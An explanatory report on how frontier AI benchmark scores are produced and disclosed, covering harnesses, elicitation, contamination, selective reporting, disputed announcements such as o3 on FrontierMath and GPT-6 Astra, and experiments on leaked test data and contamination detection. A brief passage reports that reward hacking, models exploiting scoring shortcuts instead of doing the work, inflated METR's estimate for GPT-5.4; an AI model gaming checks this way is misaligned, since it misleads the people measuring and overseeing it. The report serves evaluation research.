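# Disclosure standards for frontier AI benchmark claims

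## What a benchmark score claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to measure what a model can do. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. When companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google release a model, they usually announce a few benchmark scores and publish a longer document with more of them. Developers call this document a model card or a system card; the term model report covers both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, has more than 200 pages and gives results on more than thirty benchmarks.

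People outside the company use benchmark scores to decide whether to deploy a model, to assess it for regulators and to argue about how fast the field is moving, as Reuel, Chim and colleagues point out in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). How far they can rely on a score depends on how the evaluator produced it.

### From task to score

In the simplest kind of run, a program inserts the first GPQA Diamond question and its four options into a template, a short fixed text that asks for an answer in a certain format, and sends the result to the model. A script searches the model's reply for the letter of the chosen option and checks it against the answer key. After all 198 questions, the program divides the number of correct answers by 198. Evaluators usually repeat the whole run 8 to 32 times and average the scores, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, because a model can give different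 answers to the same question.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, compared four programs used to run GPQA Diamond. It found that they used different prompt templates, introductory instructions and temperatures, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. These differences had little effect on this test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, the average scores were between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance alone can produce with so few questions.

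Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, are harder to test. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, the model receives a code repository and a description of what needs fixing, and its fix counts as working if it passes a suite of tests. The model needs a *harness* (also called a scaffold), which is software that supplies prompts and tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and allows retries. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%.

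The harness is part of *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, effort and attempts an evaluator uses to draw out a model's performance. Letting a model run code and think at length is stronger elicitation than asking it for a quick reply. The notation *pass@k* means the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves six out of ten tasks on the first attempt, and two more on the second or third, has a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@3 of 80%.

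Who did the testing also matters. A *first-party result* is a score that the model's developer reports, such as those in Anthropic's card, most of which come from in-house tests. A *third-party result* comes from someone else. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's claims, as Epoch AI does. First-party scores are not necessarily wrong. Epoch AI reran GPQA on a selection of top models and found no statistically significant difference from the developers' own scores for any of them, though a test this small can detect only fairly large gaps.

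### Model, benchmark, score

Most announcements give the name of a model, the name of a benchmark and a number. Reuel and colleagues call this a flat triple and give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". MATH is a family of tests built from competition mathematics, but Reuel and colleagues trace the score to MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, as run and scored by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The split, meaning the part of the benchmark, is "advanced-math", and the metric, meaning the scoring rule, is accuracy.

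Even that path leaves something out. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists the 99.4% under GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to "High". GPT-5 has four such settings, and when Artificial Analysis (2025) tested them at launch, the lowest performed at about the level of GPT-4.1, an older model. Reuel and colleagues also found three organisations reporting GPT-5's score on MATH-500, with figures running from 84.7% to 98.9%. (The 98.9% is from Artificial Analysis too, perhaps for a different effort setting.)

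The model's name can be just as misleading. Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that block many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Claude Fable 5*, the testing company Vals AI explains that when Fable 5 refused a task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled it. With those answers included, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and came second in Vals AI's ranking. With every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and came 94th, as the newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Both figures are correct, but probably neither is a good measure of Fable 5's scientific knowledge, because the first includes another model's answers and the second treats every refusal as a lack of knowledge.

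Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators identify the exact system and what they call its operational context, meaning how they accessed the model and with which settings, tools and budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that unless evaluators describe how they elicited a capability, a claim about that capability is only a claim about one testing configuration.

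### What a score can be evidence for

A benchmark score can support a claim about the most a system can do or about whether it beats a competitor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats these as separate claims that need separate set-ups. To find the most a system can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and the budget a capable user would spend. To compare two systems, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and give both the same harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand.

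A benchmark can test one of these claims well and the other poorly. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out at the command line. Anthropic reports a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it quotes 37.3% from the public leaderboard, where the model ran in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. These scores are decent evidence of what each model does in its maker's harness, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.1 is the better model, because the harness changed along with the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a comparison of models has to isolate the model's contribution. In its experiments, changing the harness reversed the ranking in six of nine comparisons.

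A shared harness has the opposite weakness, because it may lack something that one model needs. OpenAI's example is GPT-5.5, which did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness preserved the relevant parts of earlier work as the interaction grew. Using a harness without that feature for every model would put them on equal terms but still understate what GPT-5.5 can do. Similarly, R&D World reports in a methodology note that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6 to 82.7 after Anthropic switched harnesses. The lower score might have been suitable for comparing models that all used the older harness, but it understated the most Opus 4.8 could do by at least eight points.

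Effort settings can change which model scores higher, so a comparison has to specify them. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, Anthropic reports 63.6% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort, where its score peaks, and 64.9% for the older Fable 5 at a higher setting, a lead of 1.3 points for the older model. Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead when both run at medium effort, and Fable 5 is ahead when both run at high effort. Anthropic attributes this to Fable 5.1 making more small changes outside the task at higher effort, which the benchmark counts as failures.

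### Rival explanations of a high score

A high score may mean that the model is good at the tasks. Four other things can produce the same number, alone or together.

One is *contamination*, which occurs when the test tasks, their answers or close variants reached the model in training, or when the model could find them during the test, say by searching the web. The model may then be recalling answers it could not have worked out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this concern about standard benchmarks generally. Researchers can sometimes measure *train-test overlap*, the share of test items that also appear, exactly or nearly, in the training data. If 40 of 500 questions appear there, the overlap is 8%. A benchmark's owner can also keep a *held-out set* of test items from developers so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. To protect its private questions, ARC Prize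 Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

Using newer questions reduces the risk that a model saw them in training, but does not always eliminate it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems from research papers posted in June 2026, and it scored 91.33% without tools. The model's training data also extends to June 2026. Anthropic says it did not check for overlap and that some contamination "cannot be ruled out".

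A score may also reflect generous elicitation, in which the developer gives the model a harness built for the benchmark, a very large budget or many attempts at each task. This is legitimate, and it is the right procedure for a claim about the most a system can do. But the score misleads readers who expect the same performance in ordinary use, or who compare it with a rival's score from a run with fewer resources.

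A developer can also select the best result. It might run a benchmark ten times and publish the top score, or run twenty benchmarks and publish the eight that look good. It can choose the effort setting after seeing the results. It can also leave out tasks, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild existing software, because the original programs did badly on the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified that leaves out 23 of the 500 problems, whose solutions did not pass reliably on the company's machines. Because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it left out, readers can calculate that GPT-5's score on all 500 would have been between about 71.5%, if it had failed all 23, and about 76%, if it had solved them all.

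The last possibility is faulty scoring. METR, a third-party evaluator, estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, where a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Scoring errors can also lower a score. Anthropic found that the hidden tests in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rejected solutions by Fable 5.1 that Anthropic considered equally valid or more rigorous. For some benchmarks, the size of the error is unknown. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses a language model for part of its grading, and according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), nobody has published a comparison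 of that grader with human judges.

An *interpretable claim* is one whose report lets a reader judge each of these four explanations, even if it doesn't rule them all out. Anthropic's admission about the June problems is useful because a reader can discount the 91.33% accordingly. The score behind an interpretable claim may still not measure anything important. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means for the benchmark in question. Full disclosure about contamination, elicitation, selection and scoring would not answer that objection.

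### An invented announcement

Suppose a company announces: "Model A scores 78% on Benchmark B." The company, the model and the benchmark are all imaginary, but the form of the sentence is common enough. From this sentence alone a reader cannot know:

- which version of Model A took the test, at what effort setting, and whether another model answered when it refused;
- whether the 78% covers all of Benchmark B, a subset, or whatever remained after the company dropped some tasks;
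- whether Model A met the tasks in training or could look up the answers, and whether anybody checked;
- what harness, tools and budget it had, and how many attempts at each task;
- how many other runs, settings and benchmarks the company tried, and whether it settled on this one before seeing the results;
- who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader is wrong;
- whether the company means the most Model A can do or a comparison with other models, and in the second case whether those models had equal conditions;
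- whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test.

These gaps can be large. Suppose the 78% is a pass@5 score. If every task is equally hard for the model and its attempts are independent, a chance p of solving a task in one attempt gives a chance of 1 − (1 − p)⁵ of solving it at least once in five. Setting this to 0.78 gives a p of about 0.26, so the model fails roughly three out of four single attempts. Or suppose the company allowed one attempt, but 30% of the tasks were in the training data and the model got all of those right. Its score on the remaining tasks is then 48/70, or about 69%.

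### The comparison with clinical trials

Medicine has terms for committing to what a trial will measure and for reporting the results. Suppose a company is testing a blood-pressure drug. Before the trial starts, the company states the design and outcomes in a dated public entry, a step called *registration*. The entry names blood pressure after twelve weeks as the *primary outcome*, the one measure on which to judge the trial. If the company later publishes a paper that features heart rate after six weeks instead, and doesn't mention the change, that is *outcome switching*. A *reporting guideline* is a checklist of what the paper must state, such as how many patients dropped out; CONSORT is the guideline for randomised trials. Researchers in other fields have a similar practice called *preregistration*, which often includes an analysis plan. For example, a psychologist might post a hypothesis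 and the intended statistical test before recruiting anyone.

The comparison with drug trials is useful because the incentives are similar. Drug companies sponsor trials of their own products and can have some choice over what they report, and AI developers are in much the same position with benchmarks. The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, models change within months. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its successor on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a slow registration process could describe a model the developer had already replaced. Second, repeating a benchmark is much cheaper than repeating a trial, which needs patients and often takes years. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the cost of one run on five AI research tasks as $1,481. Outsiders with access to the model and the tasks can therefore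 check a score far more easily than they can check a drug trial. But the low cost also lets a developer run the same test fifty times before publishing one result.

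## Disputed benchmark announcements

Since late 2024, outside checks have led to several public disputes over announced scores. The best documented involve OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Usually the score was accurate for some system under some conditions, and the dispute was about what the company had left out of its announcement.

### o3 and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard, previously unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3. In a livestream quoted by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that every existing model scored under 2% on FrontierMath, and that o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers.

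That same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. An Epoch AI contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing them by email, and many did not know who was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until the day of the o3 announcement.

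Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the secrecy a mistake and said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

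Several commenters were not reassured. A company that keeps a promise not to train on the problems can still test every trial version of a model on them and develop whichever does best. The commenters had no evidence that OpenAI had done this or had trained on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

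On April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), Epoch AI published its own result for the released o3, a score of about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all the earlier problems, a model that solved those 45 would score at least 45/290, or 15.5%. ARC Prize, which had tested a prerelease version of o3, said the public version was a different model.

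Meanwhile, o3's 25% score had alarmed some readers. One wrote in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that they were "really freaked out" by it but later decided they had overreacted. The smaller o3-mini had turned out to score 20% with eight tries at each problem, and 32% with a Python tool. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much similar help o3 had received.

Epoch AI could have avoided the first complaint by disclosing who had paid for the benchmark and who held the solutions when it launched. OpenAI would have had to publish the computing budget, harness and number of attempts behind the 25% score to avoid the second, and to state at o3's release that the released version was not the one it had tested.

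### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The model version was also the problem when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. On the website LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that people could download was a different one.

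Meta had partly disclosed this. Its announcement and the model's label on LMArena both included the word "experimental", and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised models. But in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies as a result.

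After users raised questions, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the paired replies with the votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version of Meta's Maverick consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. LMArena then rated the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and finished below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

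AiNews quotes Meta as replying that it had experimented with a "chat optimized version" that "also performs well on LM Arena". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later said that the company had fudged the Llama 4 results, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article about a more recent dispute. Meta would have left little to dispute if it had published a rating for the downloadable version next to the 1417. Readers still would not have known how many other versions Meta had tried, which matters because LMArena let developers test variants privately before choosing one to announce.

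### The Grok 3 chart

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a chart of scores on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The top scores were 93.3 for Grok 3 and 90.8 for the smaller Grok 3 mini. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high effort setting, had 86.6.

Data Phoenix explains that the two Grok scores used cons@64 ("consensus at 64"), in which the model answers each question 64 times and its most frequent answer counts. This is stricter than pass@64, which needs only one correct answer, but it still raises scores a lot when a model's mistakes vary and its correct answers agree. With one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and Grok 3 mini 82, both below the OpenAI model. An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so even the 6.7-point lead in the chart amounts to one question per paper.

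An OpenAI employee pointed out the mismatch on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that OpenAI had published misleading comparisons too. Tech Edition notes that OpenAI's comparisons had mostly been between its own models. An independent researcher then made a new chart showing nearly every model's score with 64 attempts.

xAI had published the single-attempt scores itself, so critics did not need to run anything. The chart needed the same measure for every model, or a clear label on each bar and no claim from the comparison. xAI was marketing Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI", and these single-attempt scores did not support that.

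### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar comparison in September 2026, this time between scores from different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the model, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9%, against 7.8% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but not that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness.

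ARC Prize had run Astra in both, and published the results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had explained the two settings five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model has to interpret the game again each time. It also deletes the oldest part of the record once the conversation passes 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness keeps the reasoning and summarises the older material. On the benchmark's public games, these changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

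Both harnesses are legitimate: OpenAI's has the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex, and ARC Prize's gives every company's model the same minimal interface. But OpenAI should not have compared Astra in one with Sol in the other, especially since it already knew that changing the harness had nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. TNW, which had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, later gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by naming the harness beside each score.

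The announcement led to another complaint because OpenAI kept editing the numbers after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found five altered metrics, as TNW recounts. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a test of writing software exploits went from 5.5% to 11.5%. Some edits helped competitors, including two increases for Anthropic models on a health benchmark.

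OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run. That may explain some of the edits, but not a ten-point drop. The post later restored the figures of 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 5.5% for Sol, so at least three of the five metrics ended up where they started. The edits look more like haste than a plan to inflate Astra's lead, but anyone who copied the figures on the first evening may have the wrong ones.

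Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University were more critical. They use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. When they looked up the hallucination test in Astra's system card, they could not find the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A dated note beside each edit would have met his proposal.

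### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Flaws in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark affected every developer that used it. OpenAI created it in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping the 500 that seemed sound. It became a standard part of model announcements. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (June 2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still flawed. They had inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems all failed, and judged 14 invalid.

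OpenAI's own audit, published in February 2026 as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, found more flaws. It covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws. In one example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

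Although flaws of this kind should lower scores, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from memory. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it.

OpenAI then tested a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original human fix, and had it prompt the tested model for up to 15 turns to draw out memorized details. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix when given only the task's ID number.

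These examples are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but weaker evidence of how much contamination raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish a count of the contaminated tasks. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks in training. It stopped reporting scores and asked other developers to do the same.

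Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now marks the benchmark as "Flawed". In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environment and limits on tokens (short pieces of text), which improved scores significantly. Its main graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each code repository, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix during the test.

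OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review with AI agents found 200 bad tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, as before. Others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores.

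Critics suspected that OpenAI had another motive for rejecting SWE-Bench Pro. The Chinese news portal Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), whose headline begins "Double standard?!", noted that xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI on the benchmark. The timing was awkward, but OpenAI's word was not the only evidence against the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

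Outsiders would probably have found these problems sooner if developers had published which tasks each model passed, along with its solutions. They could have noticed solutions that used function names that could not be inferred from the task.

### Which disputes become public

All of these disputes began because someone could check the claims. Epoch AI had the FrontierMath problems and could test o3 once OpenAI released it. LMArena had kept the replies and votes, xAI had published its single-attempt scores, and archived copies of OpenAI's post survived. The SWE-bench tasks were public, which made them easy to audit but also to train on.

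Many other scores come from tests that outsiders cannot run. OpenAI's announcement for Astra, for example, includes results on internal tests of design, data science and database work. A misleading score on one of these tests might never lead to a dispute. Famous companies also attract more scrutiny than obscure ones, and competitors have a reason to look for mistakes. The number of known disputes therefore does not show how often benchmark announcements mislead, or which companies mislead most often.

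All four rival explanations occur in the disputed cases, often together. A dash in the table means the dispute produced no evidence for that explanation.

| Case | Contamination | Generous elicitation | Selection | Faulty scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Possible: OpenAI had most of the solutions | Yes: heavy computing, details unpublished | Possible: the tested version was not the released one | – |
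| Maverick on LMArena | – | – | Yes: Meta announced the rating of a special version | Possible: voters may have rewarded style |
| Grok 3 on AIME 2025 | – | Yes: 64 attempts against one | Yes: the chart mixed two measures | – |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | – | Yes: OpenAI's harness for Astra only | Slight: best score at any effort setting | – |
| Edits to Astra's announcement | – | Possible: conditions may have changed between runs | Possible: OpenAI did not explain the edits in the post | Unclear: few details of the hallucination test |
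| SWE-bench Verified | Yes: models recalled fixes | Yes: scores rose with Epoch AI's new set-up | Some developers left out tasks | Yes: 82 of 138 audited tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes: models copied fixes during the test | – | – | Yes: about 30% of tasks |

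## Experiments on leaked test data

OpenAI showed that three models had seen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but not how many points this had added to their scores. Researchers can measure the effect by leaking test items on purpose. They train two models identically, except that one model's training data includes the test items, and compare the scores. They can also vary the number of copies of the test items to find out how large a leak has to be before it noticeably affects the score.

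### How much a leak can add

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used each task as its own comparison. He or she generated 2,048 small tasks, half in the database language SQLite and half in Python. Each task gives the model four options and a key, a meaningless code that a private list links to the correct option. Nothing else reveals the link, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess.

For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. Each adapter's training data included the answers to a different half of the tasks. Each answer appeared in two formats, 32 times in each. Singh then compared the two adapters on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't explain higher scores on leaked tasks.

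| Model | Language | Answer not leaked | Answer leaked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQLite | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQLite | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the largest is more than three times the smallest. Gemma gained more in SQLite and Mistral gained more in Python, so there is no standard number of points to subtract from a contaminated score. The experiment also measures only recall, because reasoning can't help with these tasks. On a real benchmark, a model may already be able to solve many of the leaked items and gain nothing from seeing them.

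In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as badly as those trained on none, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling.

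That threshold probably does not carry over to commercial models. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's 6.9 billion training tokens. The same 100 copies would be a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh data reduced the effect of a leak. But larger models benefited more from any given number of copies.

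Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about 2. One randomly chosen word can prevent a model from reproducing the rest of a long memorized solution.

The two experiments give different results for paraphrases. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, the gains vanished when the problems had new wording or new numbers. In Singh's, the leaked answers still added 3.21 to 10.31 points after rewording, probably because the reworded tasks kept the same answer key and a model could still recall which option went with each task. A model that does well on reworded questions may still have seen the answers.

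### How to measure overlap

Developers, who have the training data, can search it for test items. They usually look for shared *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Take an invented test question: "A train travels 180 miles in 3 hours. What is its average speed?" Without capitals and punctuation it has 13 words, and therefore six 8-grams:

1. a train travels 180 miles in 3 hours
2. train travels 180 miles in 3 hours what
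3. travels 180 miles in 3 hours what is
4. 180 miles in 3 hours what is its
5. miles in 3 hours what is its average
6. in 3 hours what is its average speed

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "A train travels 180 miles in 3 hours. What is its average speed?" and a worksheet in the training data contains "A train travels 180 miles in 3 hours. What is its speed in miles per hour?" The worksheet contains the first four of the benchmark question's six 8-grams (sequences of eight consecutive words), an overlap of 67%. It lacks the last two because they include the word "average". A rule that flags every question with more than 30% overlap would catch this one. A rule that looks for shared 13-grams would miss it, because the benchmark question's only 13-gram is the whole question.

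Suppose the training data has this instead: "How fast, on average, does a locomotive go if it covers 180 miles in three hours?" The answer is still 60 miles per hour, but the two questions have no 8-gram in common. The test question also shares no 8-gram with a Spanish translation, "Un tren recorre 180 millas en 3 horas. ¿Cuál es su velocidad media?" Both rules would report no overlap in either case.

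The 8-gram rule can also raise false alarms. A page with a description of the same journey followed by "What is its fuel consumption?" matches four of the six 8-grams without revealing the speed. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports similar false alarms for different multiple-choice questions with the same options. Missed paraphrases matter because, in the same paper, models trained on rephrased test questions matched GPT-4 on three widely used benchmarks.

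Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such near-copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They counted a training item as a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. When they ran published filters on the duplicates, the filters caught very few:

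| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (shared 13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and an ordinary function that does so counts as a duplicate even if its author had never heard of MBPP. Developers might not want to remove all such code. But the filters also missed exact copies at least once. Olmo 3's data contained copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which its developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed the error.

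An overlap rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its 8-grams appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, which gave a rate of 13.8%. They also hid a word or a wrong option in each question and asked six models to fill the gap, which gave an average rate of 72.5%. The first figure counts questions that are on the web, and the second probably includes many words that a fluent model could predict from context, so neither is the share of MMLU in any model's training data.

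### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for signs of leakage in a model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence on test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such detectors in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers, and checked whether the detectors could tell that half from the other. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

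The leak raised the model's average score by 8.8 points. The best detector, which needs a sample of data resembling the training data, had an AUROC of 89%. Wang and colleagues then trained the model with *reinforcement learning*, a standard stage in building reasoning models that rewards correct answers to practice problems. Although this stage used only clean problems, the best detector's AUROC fell to 80%. A simpler detector, based on the probability the model assigns to a text, fell from 75% to 61%. After a longer run of 156 training steps, the simpler detectors performed close to chance.

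The contaminated model still had an advantage of about five points after reinforcement learning, averaging 45.6% against 40.5% for a clean model given the same reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues traced the loss of evidence to clipping, a technique that limits how far each training step can change the model. Without clipping, the simpler detector's AUROC fell by 2 points instead of 14. Because clipping is common, a developer could hide contamination without intending to.

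Detectors did even worse when the leak came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and trained them on the test questions. One model's score rose by almost 12 points on average, but nearly all the detectors performed at about chance.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods of detecting contamination on 25 models. The methods were right in 201 of 335 tests, or 60%. The most reliable one compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen. If the two sets differ in style or difficulty, this method can give a false positive. A second method generates its own comparison questions, but a benchmark is too small to train a good generator. The third, CoDeC, flagged every dataset as contaminated in one series of 32 tests and was right in 16.

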